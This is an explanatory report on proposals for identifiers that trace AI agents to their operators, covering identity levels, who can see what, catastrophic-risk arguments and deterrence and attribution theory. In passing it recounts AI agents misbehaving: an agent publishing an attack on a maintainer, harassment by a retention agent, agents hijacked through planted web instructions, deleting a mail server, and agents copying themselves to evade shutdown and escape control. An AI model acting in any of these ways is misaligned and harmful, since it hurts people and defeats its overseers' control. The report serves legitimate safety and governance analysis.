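# Catastrophic-risk arguments for traceable AI agent identity

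## What it means to trace an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as browsing, running code or paying for things, with little step-by-step direction from a person. The research institute Stanford HAI (2026) gives the example of travel, where a chatbot can draft an itinerary but an agent can search booking sites, weigh prices against what it has learned about the traveller's tastes and budget, and buy the tickets with a stored card. Ordinary software can buy tickets too, but it needs exact instructions, whereas an agent can adapt to a loose request (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Infrastructure for AI Agents*).

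Tracing an agent means working back from something it did to whoever put it to work. Some AI safety researchers and officials want agents to carry identifiers that would make this possible. They want investigators to be able to trace an incident to a responsible person or company, authorities to find agents that no one is responsible for, and governments to see what agents are doing, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

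An *agent identifier* is a label or credential that distinguishes an agent, or its actions, from others. An identifier alone may not reveal who is responsible for the agent, just as a bicycle's serial number does not reveal its owner unless the buyer registered it. An *owner binding* is the equivalent of that registration, a verifiable link from the identifier to the person or organisation responsible. *Traceability* is the ability to get from an observed action to that party, through an identifier or by other means. *Attribution* is the resulting finding about who is responsible, which investigators hold with varying confidence.

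### The chain behind one action

Even a simple action by an agent involves several parties. The *operator* is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and may have to answer for what it does. The *provider* is the company that hosts the AI model the agent calls, and it keeps the account records. The provider need not have built the model. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) counts companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI as providers because they serve open-source models to paying customers. The *host* runs the machine that holds the agent's own program. The host is often a cloud company, but sometimes it is the operator, using a laptop. The program acts through *tools*, such as a browser, an email account or a phone line. The *affected party* is whoever receives the resulting message or traffic.

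*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a document with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, divides the work of keeping agents traceable among model developers, agent developers, deployers and cloud platforms. One company can fill several of these roles, or a different company can fill each. The document's test of success is whether someone can establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation.

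Agents can lengthen the chain themselves. An agent may create *sub-agents* to do parts of its task, and these often vanish when the task is finished. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the legal problem that each new agent is separated from a responsible person who may not know it exists. An agent can also pass work to another agent already running, and then somebody has to establish whether anyone authorised the handover. The work may cross several companies' systems. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), a proposal to the body that sets the internet's technical standards, gives this as a reason accountability is hard.

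### What each party can see

Chocron and colleagues mention a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service. Suppose the operator is a small retailer tracking its competitors' prices. The agent's program runs on a rented server. It fetches a page of prices and sends the text to the provider's model, which returns an instruction to fetch another page. The retailer forgot to set a sensible stopping rule, so the program repeats this loop thousands of times an hour until the price service becomes very slow.

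The price service's logs show the network address, time and page for each request in the flood, but they do not identify the model's provider or the account. The provider records the input, output, time, session and account for each call to its model. But it does not see the requests that leave the rented server, and it is handling many other sessions at the same moment. Neither side can link the action to the account from its own records, a problem Chocron and colleagues call the observability gap.

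Chocron and colleagues grant that human attackers pose this problem too, and that investigators do solve individual cases by combining platform records, server logs, payment trails and legal process. In the example, the company that rents out the server presumably knows its customer. But they worry about the time each investigation takes, given how many incidents agents could generate.

Some chains also have no provider. An operator with enough hardware can download a model and run it privately, and then no outside company holds an account record for its use. Chocron and colleagues leave these agents out of their scope.

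### Six levels of identity resolution

*Identity resolution* is how precisely a system identifies an agent. It determines how much the price service can learn about the agent, from nothing to the operator's legal name.

| Level | What the affected party learns | Familiar example |
|---|---|---|
| No identification | Nothing that sets the agent apart from a person or an ordinary program | An anonymous visit to a website |
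| A flag | "This is an agent" | A recorded notice that the caller is a machine |
| Provider or model | Whose product is acting, or which model | A courier's uniform |
| Persistent pseudonym | This is the same agent or account as last time | A username on a forum |
| Accountable pseudonym | Someone answers for the agent, and a third party can find out who | A car's licence plate |
| Named operator | The operator's legal name | The signature on a contract |

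Most of these already exist in some form. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, which amounts to a flag. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) observe in *IDs for AI Systems* that a person told this may still not know which system it is. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent goes a level further by attaching a cryptographic signature to its web requests, so a website can check that a request came from that product and not from an impersonator. The signature does not identify the customer.

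A persistent pseudonym can link an AI agent's actions to one another without revealing who runs it, as a case from February 2026 shows. As the software developer Simon Willison (2026) recounted, a GitHub account called @crabby-rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, turned it down, and the agent behind the account published a blog post attacking him. Anyone could look up the account's other activity on GitHub, but the username didn't identify its operator. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh described the agent as "of unknown ownership", though the operator later came forward.

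An *accountable pseudonym* also hides the operator's name from the people the agent deals with, but someone can link it to that name under set conditions. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) compare it to a licence plate, from which the registry can learn much more than a passer-by can. In their version, a business dealing with an agent could ignore its identity, check only that a registered identifier exists, or ask the registry for more information. In *identity escrow*, a third party holds the name and releases it only under set conditions. Chan, Wei and colleagues cite internet service providers as a rough precedent, since they can hand over information about their users in a criminal investigation.

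The table ranks the levels by what the affected party learns about a particular agent, but an investigator with a court order might order the middle levels differently. A signature that leads to a provider could be more useful to that investigator than a username, because the provider has account records to search, while the username may lead only to a throwaway email address. Even an account may not reveal who the user is, because some services know their users only by pseudonym, as Chan, Wei and colleagues note.

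### Operator, agent or instance

An identifier can pick out an operator, an agent, or an *instance*, meaning one running copy of an agent. This is the identifier's granularity, which is separate from resolution. The identity consultant Heather Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that standards engineers have not always precisely distinguished a piece of software from a running copy of it.

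Suppose the retailer runs 500 copies of its price-monitoring agent and one of them goes wrong. If every request carried the retailer's name, the price service would know whom to contact, but the retailer would still have to work out which copy to stop. If each copy instead carried its own random number, the price service could block only the faulty copy without learning who owns it. How precisely an identifier singles out an agent therefore doesn't determine whether it reveals the owner.

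Chan, Kolt and colleagues treat an instance of an AI agent as roughly one chat session, and they count a regenerated reply as a new instance. Existing labels mostly do not identify instances. Of those they reviewed, user accounts only separate one user's activity from another's, while the access tokens that online services issue usually identify a user or a device, and only within one service. Network addresses change, and several people may share one. Chan, Kolt and colleagues want an identifier closer to an aircraft's tail number, which picks out one particular Boeing 747 and can also lead to information about others of its type.

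At that scale, agents are harder to identify because they multiply. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that some systems create, clone and destroy agents so quickly that lasting credentials become unworkable, and that such agents need short-lived ones. Hadfield and colleagues ask for a system that can follow agents as they split, copy themselves or merge, whether they exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. One answer is to record which agent created which. If a single agent creates hundreds of others for an influence campaign, each aimed at a different person, linking them all to the original agent would let an investigator treat the campaign as one incident.

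### What counts as catastrophic

California has written a definition of catastrophic risk into law, and it makes a usable yardstick. Under *California SB 53* (2025), which applies to developers of the most powerful models, the risk must be a foreseeable and material one that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things:

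- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

An overloaded price service and a nasty blog post fall far below that threshold. Such cases can still show whether anyone can trace an agent, but they are weak evidence about how a catastrophe would unfold. The definition also requires a single incident, so it leaves out damage that many agents do a little at a time.

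### Misuse, misalignment and ownerless agents

*Misuse* is the deliberate use of an agent to cause harm. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a romance-scam agent that talks to hundreds of victims, each of whom sees only the invented persona. *Misalignment* occurs when an agent pursues aims or uses methods that its operator did not intend. In their example, a customer-retention agent told to reduce cancellations discovers that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment. Much accidental harm has more ordinary causes, such as the bad settings in the retailer's price-monitoring agent.

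Hijacking is hard to classify as either misuse or misalignment. An attacker can plant instructions on a web page, and an agent that reads the page may start sending out private data. The attacker has misused the agent, but a trace leads to the operator, who may have been careless at worst. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that an agent deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge. Tracing that agent would have led to its owner, who was the victim.

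An *ownerless agent* is one that runs with no person or organisation controlling it. The term describes who is in charge, so it can overlap with either kind of harm. For example, a fraudster's agent could keep defrauding people after the fraudster's arrest. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one way an agent could become ownerless. The agent copies itself, obtains computing power and evades shutdown, and copies that the organisation believes it has switched off keep running.

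A person can also build an agent that is hard to regain control of. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), which considers what happens to agents after their principals die, describes secure hardware on which an agent generates and seals its own cryptographic keys. Nobody, including the person who deployed the agent, can then extract the keys or sign in its place. Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024, runs agents on this kind of hardware. They hold their own digital wallets, create successors and issue tokens to pay their running costs. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the possibility that an agent without human oversight could function normally for a long time. If it then did harm, a search for a responsible owner might fail.

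From the outside, an agent with no owner looks much like one whose owner is hiding. Shambaugh's attacker turned out to have an owner who was hiding. By contrast, the runaway copies in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* would remain attributable to the organisation that first deployed them, although nobody there oversees them any more. An accurate owner binding can therefore lead to someone who cannot switch the agent off.

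## The published case for agent identifiers

The problem of identifying AI agents came up repeatedly at IETF 127, a 2026 meeting of internet standards engineers in San Francisco. Flanagan came away asking why anyone wants to identify them. Researchers have offered several answers since 2023. An identifier might deter people from misusing agents, help someone stop an agent that is doing damage, keep ownerless agents away from money and dangerous materials, or let governments see where agents are operating. These purposes depend on different facts, so an identifier could serve one well and another hardly at all.

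### From attributability to agent IDs

OpenAI published an early version of the argument in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), where Yonadav Shavit and colleagues recommended attributability, among other practices. They reasoned that careless or malicious users may hold back if someone is likely to trace the harm back to them, even when nobody can prevent them from causing it.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that agents reduce human involvement, so an agent can take many consequential steps before anyone notices. An agent's skill also doesn't depend on its user's, so a capable enough agent might help an untrained person develop a biological or chemical weapon. According to the paper, managing such risks requires knowing who uses agents, and where, why and how. It calls this knowledge visibility and proposes getting it from agent identifiers,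 monitoring agents as they run, and logs of what they did.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues then worked out what an ID might contain. Their identifier has one part for the AI system and another for the instance. It links to documentation of the system, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. A website can rely on such an ID only if nobody altered it in transit, the stated issuer issued it, it belongs to the agent presenting it, and the issuer deserves trust. Encryption and digital signatures can help with forgery and tampering. Chan, Kolt and colleagues leave aside whom to trust.

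Chan, Wei and colleagues explain in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that existing labels can't reliably identify agents. An access token works within only one service, so it can't show that the agent flooding a forum is the same one sending malformed requests to a search engine. Tokens also don't cover dealings between two agents or connect a sub-agent to the agent that created it. If the forum cancels the token, the agent can continue elsewhere. Network addresses are too unreliable to make up for these limits.

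The link between sub-agents and their origin matters most in a scenario from Chan, Kolt and colleagues. A user sets up an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent creates sub-agents at several AI companies. The phone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of its calls. When victims complain, the police take the IDs to the companies running the sub-agents, with a warrant if necessary, and follow the links back to the original agent and its user.

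This works only if a company can see one instance creating another. A user could break the link by manually copying text from an old session into a new one, or by building an agent out of models from two companies, neither of which sees the whole agent. A company could look for suspicious similarities between one user's sessions, but the authors think this is invasive and may be appropriate only where the stakes are high. Chan, Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no methods existed for determining when an agent has created a sub-agent.

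### Official support

By late 2025 the idea had appeared in official documents, which mostly adopt it without adding much to the argument. In the second update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote that investigators need to determine which system caused a harm and under whose authority it acted. But they judged it too early to tell whether agent IDs would prove effective or practical at scale, and listed cost, fit with existing systems, and resistance to tampering as open problems.

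The 2026 Singapore document on research priorities lists traceable identity as one of ten principles for managing agents. According to the document, identifiers would let others check whom they are dealing with and attribute actions afterwards, and would support intervention when an agent malfunctions. It also acknowledges that determined adversaries can get round most methods of monitoring deployed AI systems.

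Doug Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, argued in August 2026 that agents may need something like a digital birth certificate, according to Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity 'on its head'* (2026). Government networks try to give each user as little access as possible, but an agent working independently may need a great deal. The agencies have no common identity system for deciding what each agent may reach, and Cossa's office planned to begin testing one that autumn. This is a narrower argument, for access control inside government networks. Such a system could limit the damage from a hijacked agent there, but it has little bearing on whether anyone can trace an agent on the open internet.

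This support is less independent than it looks, because Alan Chan, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, is the first author of all three papers on visibility, IDs and infrastructure, and also contributed to the Singapore document.

### Accountability and catastrophe

Much of the published case for identifiers concerns ordinary accountability. Besides the scam calls, Chan, Kolt and colleagues describe a recommendation agent that malfunctions and spams discussion forums, and a user who wants to check that nobody has hijacked another person's agent. Chan, Wei and colleagues mention a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from fake accounts. They also suggest that a bound identity could help prove that an agent made a contract on someone's behalf, and that people will do more business with agents if they have someone to sue. These are good reasons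 to want identifiers, but the harms fall far below California's threshold for a catastrophe.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues also claim only a modest benefit for IDs. They note that in the scam-call case, the police could ask internet providers to trace the network addresses, so IDs might merely save time. Saving time is a small benefit when the harm is a run of scam calls, but it could be a very large one if an agent were moving through hospital networks.

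An argument about catastrophe therefore needs more steps than these papers usually spell out. The lists below include these steps for each purpose. Steps marked "empirical" are claims about the world that could be false, while the others are choices about how to design or run the system.

### Deterring an attacker

The argument that Shavit and colleagues made about harm in general would run as follows for a catastrophe:

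1. Governments or companies require agents to carry identifiers that lead to their operators.
2. A person planning a catastrophic attack can't easily use an agent without one. (empirical)
3. The identifier would still lead to that person after a serious effort to hide. (empirical)
4. The person believes this, and fears the consequences enough to give up. (empirical)

Step 2 looks weak because an attacker can download a model and run it privately. Chan, Ezell and colleagues raise this problem and consider who else could press for identifiers. Cloud companies could ask anyone running large numbers of agents for proof that they use identifiers, and banks and other services could refuse agents without them. But an agent might use a website as a person would, or get past an identity check with forged or stolen documents.

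Step 3 is also difficult because a person could lend an ID to someone else, much as an adult can buy alcohol for a minor. Worse, an attacker could make an agent appear to belong to someone else. Chan, Kolt and colleagues worry that investigators who relied too heavily on IDs would then accuse innocent users, who might lack the money or expertise to show what went wrong. They advise against treating an ID as conclusive evidence.

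### Stopping an agent in time

Deterrence does nothing about an agent that misbehaves against its operator's wishes. Here the hope is that somebody can find the right off switch:

1. Someone notices that an agent is doing damage. (empirical)
2. The agent has shown a genuine ID to a service it is using or harming. (empirical)
3. The ID leads to a company that can shut down the agent and its sub-agents. (empirical)
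4. The company does so before the damage becomes catastrophic. (empirical)

Chan, Kolt and colleagues give the example of a malfunctioning recommendation agent. Several services notice trouble and report the same ID to the company running the agent, which investigates, shuts it down and tells the user. The services never need the user's name. Chan and colleagues admit that the company might not respond, and that they don't know how much harm such disruption would do.

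Step 2 is more plausible for accidents than for attacks. An operator who means no harm has no reason to remove the ID, although an agent trying to escape control might have one. Step 2 is even less plausible for cyberattacks, because IDs work when a service checks for them, and an agent that breaks in through a software flaw bypasses that check.

### Keeping ownerless agents out

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) come closest to an explicit argument about catastrophe. They begin with the cyberattack that OpenAI's agents carried out on the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators eventually traced those agents to OpenAI, so tracing can succeed without the proposed ID system. The paper's concern is future attacks, in which a malicious operator might cover their tracks or an AI with no human in charge might run itself on poorly monitored computers.

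In neither case would the agent volunteer an honest ID. What could matter is its inability to produce one:

1. Agents with no owner exist, or will, and some could do catastrophic harm. (empirical)
2. To do it they need things that other people control, such as money, AI chips or biological materials. (empirical)
3. The suppliers of those things demand an ID, and registries issue IDs only to agents with a responsible person behind them.
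4. An ownerless agent can't steal an ID, keep using an old one or find a supplier who doesn't ask. (empirical)

Hadfield and colleagues want stricter requirements for opening bank accounts, renting AI chips and synthesising biological materials, which is what step 3 calls for. But businesses would not have to consult the pseudonymous registry at the centre of their proposal. An optional check might build trust between honest parties. It would do little against the two cases they use to motivate the proposal, unless the most important suppliers all chose to check.

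They also identify a serious gap in step 4. An agent shut out of ordinary banking could accumulate money in cryptocurrencies, which lack an identity layer. They suggest that AI companies train agents to refuse unregulated currencies unless a human authorises it, but this wouldn't stop an agent that someone had retrained. An agent could also outlive its owner or escape control while its ID remained valid, so registries would need to make IDs expire and require someone to renew them.

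The proposal came out of a two-day workshop in August 2026 with 25 participants from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. It describes a design but reports no trial.

### Showing governments what agents are doing

Some dangers may be invisible to anyone watching a single agent. Chan, Ezell and colleagues point to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading programs fed off one another. They also note that many agents built on the same model could share a weakness and fail together. One agent moving money quickly may be harmless, while a vast number doing it at once could cause a crash. A monitoring system could use identifiers to work out which agents were dealing with each other. For this to reduce catastrophic risk, several things have to happen:

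1. Agents attach identifiers to what they do in sensitive areas such as finance.
2. Someone combines the records of different companies.
3. The combined records reveal a danger early enough to matter. (empirical)
4. A government understands the warning and has the power and will to act on it. (empirical)

The authors accept that visibility isn't sufficient by itself, because the people agents harm may have no power to intervene. Part of their concern falls outside California's definition of catastrophe, which covers only single incidents. A society that slowly came to rely on faulty agents for essential services could suffer greatly without such an incident.

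This purpose seems to require the least identifying information. A regulator can count agents in a market without knowing who owns them, and the authors say that officials should get only the detail their task requires. But a correct total sometimes requires names. The US commodity futures regulator, for example, collects identifying information from large traders so that it can add up what each one holds across accounts and brokers. For other questions, totals from companies might be enough, and Hadfield and colleagues propose regular company reports on how deployed models behave.

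### Identity and intent

An agent can be dangerous even when its identity is known. Reyzelman (2026) objects in *Intent, Not Identity* that the identity systems now being built for agents will show a website's operator "who's knocking" but not whether to let the agent in. Zenity's *Beyond Authorization* gives the example of a company whose records may show that an agent is allowed to download a customer list, but not whether it is doing so to prepare a quarterly review or because it has read a malicious instruction planted by an outsider. Zenity sells security products for agents, so it has a commercial interest in the point, but the example is sound.

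Hijacking makes the problem worse, because an agent could carry a genuine ID from a respectable operator while following an attacker's orders. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI developers' figures for models released up to July 2025 showed that attackers with ten tries could hijack a model with planted instructions about half the time.

This objection is strong against using identity to decide which agents to let in, but much weaker against using it to trace an agent afterwards. A company that synthesises DNA needs to know what a customer will do with an order, and a name is poor evidence of that. An investigator after an attack already knows what happened and wants to know who was behind it.

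Defenders of IDs reply that an ID can include more than a name. Hadfield and colleagues would let an agent's registered profile describe its goals, what it is allowed to do and who authorised it. A malicious operator could lie, but if an agent registered to book holidays tried to order a toxin, the mismatch would give the supplier a reason to stop the sale.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest that a trusted outsider could check an agent's history for planted instructions and add a certificate to its ID. This would mean a serious loss of privacy, because the outsider would see the whole history. Certifiers can also be careless. Chan, Wei and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. A 2009 analysis they cite found that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than the uncertified ones, apparently because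 untrustworthy sites were keener to have the badge. A certificate for agents could attract untrustworthy applicants in the same way.

### Who controls the identifiers

As more services require IDs, whoever issues and checks them gains power. Chan, Ezell and colleagues discuss this objection to their own proposal at length. A handful of companies dominate cloud computing, so having them watch for unidentified agents would mean having them watch much of society. If useful services accepted agents only from certified companies, people would be under strong pressure to use those companies, even ones that kept excessive logs or served speakers of less common languages badly. Heavier reliance on a few companies could also increase the damage when one of them failed, adding to the kind of risk that IDs were meant to reduce.

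Governments could abuse the system too. Chan, Kolt and colleagues warn that an overreaching government could force companies to reveal who is behind particular agents, and that political actors might try to use people's personal agents to influence their votes. Chan, Wei and colleagues add that losing anonymity could discourage whistleblowers. Centralised registration already has official backing in China, where the Cyberspace Administration called in 2026 for a central platform on which people could look up an agent's developer, how it is deployed and what it can do.

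In reply, Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest starting with voluntary standards and free software for adding identifiers, so that people who run their own agents don't have to go through a big company. Their model is Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically gives websites free security certificates. They also suggest that courts and regulators could treat operators who use identifiers more leniently, instead of having services block everyone else. Chan, Kolt and colleagues recommend limited experiments and doubt that a universal requirement is warranted. Under their proposal, services could limit how fast an agent without an ID can act but would still let it in.

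These measures would reduce the concentration of power, but some of them would also weaken the catastrophic-risk argument for agent IDs. Chan, Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary standards might provide no information about malicious use. Free automatic IDs would help people avoid depending on large companies, but if anyone could get one without proving who they were, it would be little help in identifying who was responsible.

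Their suggestion of requiring identifiers only for the most dangerous tools avoids much of this conflict. A laboratory that handles pathogens could require a named person behind every agent with almost no effect on most people's everyday privacy. The approach can do less about cyberattacks, because an agent may need little more than computing power and an internet connection to carry one out. Cloud providers are best placed to demand an ID in those cases, but their power is a large part of the objection.

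## Deterrence theory: when the prospect of being traced prevents an attack

The deterrence argument for agent identifiers depends on a would-be attacker giving up because they might be caught. Economists usually model this decision following Gary Becker, who argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1974) that a person commits an offence if they expect to do better from it than from spending their time and money on something else. In his view, criminals need not have unusual motives, because the different costs and benefits they face are enough to explain what they do.

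### The expected sanction

Suppose an attacker would gain *g* from an attack and lose *f* if traced and punished, which happens with probability *p*. If the attacker keeps the gain either way and is indifferent to risk, the attack is worth *g* − *pf* on average. This is negative when *p* is greater than *g*/*f*, and the attacker then has no reason to attack.

An attacker who stands to gain $1 million, and who would pay $5 million to avoid the prison sentence, can expect a net gain only if the chance of punishment is below 0.2. The expected sanction is $500,000 if that chance is 0.1 and $1.5 million if it is 0.3.

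The probability of punishment, *p*, depends not only on tracing but also on whether somebody notices the attack and whether a court or government can punish the culprit. Suppose that victims notice every attack, investigators trace half of them, and courts punish 30% of the people traced. Then *p* is 0.15 and the attack goes ahead. An identifier system that raised the tracing rate to 80% would increase *p* to 0.24, enough to deter this attacker. But if courts could punish only 10% of the people traced, *p* could never exceed 0.1, even with perfect tracing.

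With the same $5 million sanction, the improvement from 0.15 to 0.24 newly deters only people who stand to gain between $750,000 and $1.2 million from an attack. Anyone who stood to gain less was already deterred, and anyone who stands to gain more still attacks. We can't tell from the model how many would-be attackers are in that range.

No probability is high enough to deter some people. If an attacker values the attack at $6 million, *p* would have to be 1.2, which is impossible. The same is true of someone with an ordinary gain who expects to die in the attack and so has little to fear from prison. Harsher penalties could deter some of these people, but there is a limit to how harsh they can get. Someone who already faces life in prison for one murder faces little extra punishment for killing a thousand people. The victims' losses affect the formula only if they lead to a heavier punishment,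 so a small gain could tempt someone into doing enormous harm.

There is some evidence that the chance of punishment deters crime more than its severity does. Becker cites two studies of seven serious felonies in the United States, including burglary, robbery and murder, which usually found that the probability of conviction had the larger effect. In Becker's model, this implies that offenders like taking risks. The finding supports the case for tracing, although evidence about crimes such as car theft may not apply well to people who plan mass murder.

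### Attribution as a matter of degree

The formula treats an attacker as either traced or not, but investigators are usually only partly confident about who was responsible, as Rid and Buchanan (2014) argue in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*. They divide attribution into a technical question (how the intruder got in), an operational question (how the whole attack was organised) and a strategic question (who was responsible and why). Investigators tend to become less confident as they move from the first question to the last, since they can rarely infer a motive from malicious code.

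This makes *p* the chance that the evidence will be strong enough for somebody to act on, which depends on the action. A provider may close an account on suspicion, while a prosecutor has to persuade a court. The same agent ID could therefore make an attacker likely to lose an account but unlikely to go to prison.

The effort put into an investigation also varies, and Rid and Buchanan think the damage often determines it. A company may not bother to find out who was behind an intrusion that did no obvious harm. The investigation of Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions discovered in 1998 at the US Department of Defense, NASA and several universities, was much larger. The FBI was overwhelmed at first. Military intelligence then joined and combined the digital evidence with intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspected buildings, which might show newly installed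 communications equipment. Investigators eventually attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

In 2014, the security company CrowdStrike linked several coordinated breaches to a Chinese military unit without an identifier system. One of its researchers noticed the handle "cpyy" in the breaches. Registration data connected the handle to a name, and an online photo album connected the name to the unit's headquarters in Shanghai. The handle worked as a persistent pseudonym, and its user carelessly exposed the link to a real identity that an owner binding would provide by design.

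If more damaging attacks are investigated more thoroughly, a catastrophic attack should be easier to attribute than a minor one. But investigating Moonlight Maze took the resources of a superpower. Rid and Buchanan think that states with very capable intelligence agencies are better at attribution than even the best private companies, so the chance of tracing an attack could depend as much on the victim's country as on the size of the disaster.

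### Better information can weaken deterrence

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) showed in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* that better information only sometimes helps a defender deter attacks. In their model, several potential attackers face one defender, who sees an imperfect signal of whether an attack happened and who did it. The defender benefits from retaliating against the guilty party but is worse off after retaliating against an innocent one.

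The defender can make three kinds of mistake. It can raise a false alarm, as the Democratic National Committee did in 2018 when it told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database that turned out to be a test by hackers the Michigan Democratic Party had hired. It can miss a real attack, as Iran did for over a year while the Stuxnet worm wrecked its centrifuges and its engineers blamed faulty parts. Or it can detect a real attack and blame the wrong party.

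False alarms weaken deterrence in this model because an attacker compares the chance of punishment after attacking with the chance after doing nothing. The attacker in the earlier example faces a 0.24 chance of punishment after attacking. If false alarms create a 0.05 chance of the same punishment after doing nothing, attacking adds only 0.19 to the risk. That is below the break-even point of 0.2, so attacking is worthwhile again.

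When one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others can attack more safely. Wolitzky told MIT News that if the United States blamed Russia and China for everything, North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity. Misaligned agents might have a similar effect. If agents often did serious damage that nobody intended, a person who had ordered an attack could more plausibly blame a malfunction.

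Baliga and colleagues found four changes that always strengthen deterrence in their model:

- detecting more attacks, if the defender always identifies the newly detected attackers correctly;
- reducing false alarms;
- detecting more attacks of every kind, without making the attackers any harder to identify;
- missing an attack altogether, when the alternative is to detect it but be too unsure of the culprit to punish them.

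An attack that the defender can't confidently attribute makes the evidence about everyone else harder to interpret. For instance, if forged IDs often implicated a particular company, a genuine ID from that company would become less convincing.

Two other changes can backfire. One is making strong evidence stronger, which Baliga and colleagues illustrate with North Korea. Suppose the United States sees suspicious traffic from North Korean servers after three-quarters of attacks, but also a quarter of the time when there has been no attack. The United States would retaliate only if it thought an attack was at least 50% likely. North Korea would gain a third as much from an attack as it would lose from retaliation. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, North Korea takes a quarter of its opportunities to attack.

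American analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, and they find it in a quarter of attacks. This makes suspicious traffic without the snippet weaker evidence of an attack. If North Korea kept attacking at the old rate, such traffic would mean only a 40% chance that an attack had happened, which is too low for the United States to retaliate. North Korea can therefore attack more often, and in the new equilibrium it attacks at a third of its opportunities.

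Agent IDs could have the same effect. Once most agents carry them, an investigator who traces an attack to a company's servers but finds no ID may reason that the company's own agents would have had one. A company that removed the ID from its agent before attacking would then look less guilty than it would have before IDs existed.

The other change that can backfire is detecting more attacks whose perpetrators are hard to identify. Baliga and colleagues imagine Iran facing attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliating only when it is more than 75% sure of the culprit. At first Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks. It then learns to detect them all, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. Signs of a Saudi attack no longer make Iran sure enough to retaliate, so Saudi Arabia attacks more. Some Saudi attacks look Israeli, so Iran soon loses confidence in signs of Israeli attacks too.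 In the new equilibrium both countries attack whenever they can and Iran never retaliates. The example uses invented numbers and shows only that this can happen. Still, a system that flagged many more agent attacks but often named the wrong operator could weaken deterrence.

A defender can do better by committing in advance to a policy of retaliation, which in the model always reduces attacks. The best policy may involve retaliating less when the evidence is especially ambiguous, so it isn't simply to punish more severely across the board. The extra threats should target the attackers who are easiest to deter, rather than the most aggressive ones. These are attackers whose attacks are easy to attribute or who respond strongly to a greater risk of punishment.

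### Framing an innocent operator

Attackers can also fake the evidence used to trace them. During the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, Russian military hackers launched a cyberattack through North Korean network addresses. Technical clues and political motive first led analysts to blame North Korea, according to E-International Relations, and confidently attributing the attack to Russia required intelligence held by the FBI.

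Baliga and colleagues considered which parties an attacker would frame if it could imitate others. Other things being equal, the attacker prefers to imitate parties that are aggressive, easy to imitate, or easy to detect and identify. The last preference is a problem for agent IDs because, if an honest company's agents nearly always carry a verifiable ID, evidence pointing to that company is especially persuasive and a stolen ID is especially valuable.

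A good reputation gives a company some protection against being framed, because investigators may doubt that it would launch an attack. An attacker might therefore do best to frame a company with reliable IDs whose agents have caused trouble before. Framing can also weaken deterrence, because investigators who know that IDs are easy to steal will hesitate to act on a genuine one.

Blaming the wrong party for an attack can be dangerous even when nobody intends the mistake. In 1998, as the United States prepared for possible military action against Iraq, someone broke into American military networks through computers in Abu Dhabi. Investigators initially blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. An attack by an AI agent that seemed to come from a hostile state could lead to the same mistake, with less time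 to correct it.

Even an accurate ID may lead to someone who is only part of the operation. *Honing Cyber Attribution* discusses how states can hide their role by delegating attacks to hackers outside government. An owner binding would then identify the hired hacker, but investigators would still have to prove who hired them.

### The evidence from terrorism

For catastrophic attacks, the closest evidence comes from terrorism. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press (2013) asked whether a state could secretly give terrorists a nuclear weapon and escape retaliation. No such attack had occurred, so they studied a decade of conventional terrorist attacks.

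Lieber and Press found that attackers were much more likely to be identified when their attacks were deadlier. Across all attacks in the database they used, researchers could identify the attacker only 40–45% of the time, as Leah (2013) notes in *Article Review 25*. For attacks that killed at least 100 people, the rate was about three-quarters. For attacks that killed ten or more on the soil of the United States or a major ally, it was 36 out of 37, according to Lieber and Press's summary, *The Sham of All Fears* (2013).

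Few of these successes required exotic forensics. International Security's policy brief on the research, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, credits phone intercepts, computer surveillance, informants, routine detective work and tips from allies. Terrorists also make attribution easier by claiming some attacks, but Press points out that the United States had firmly attributed the September 11 attacks to al-Qaeda well before the group claimed them.

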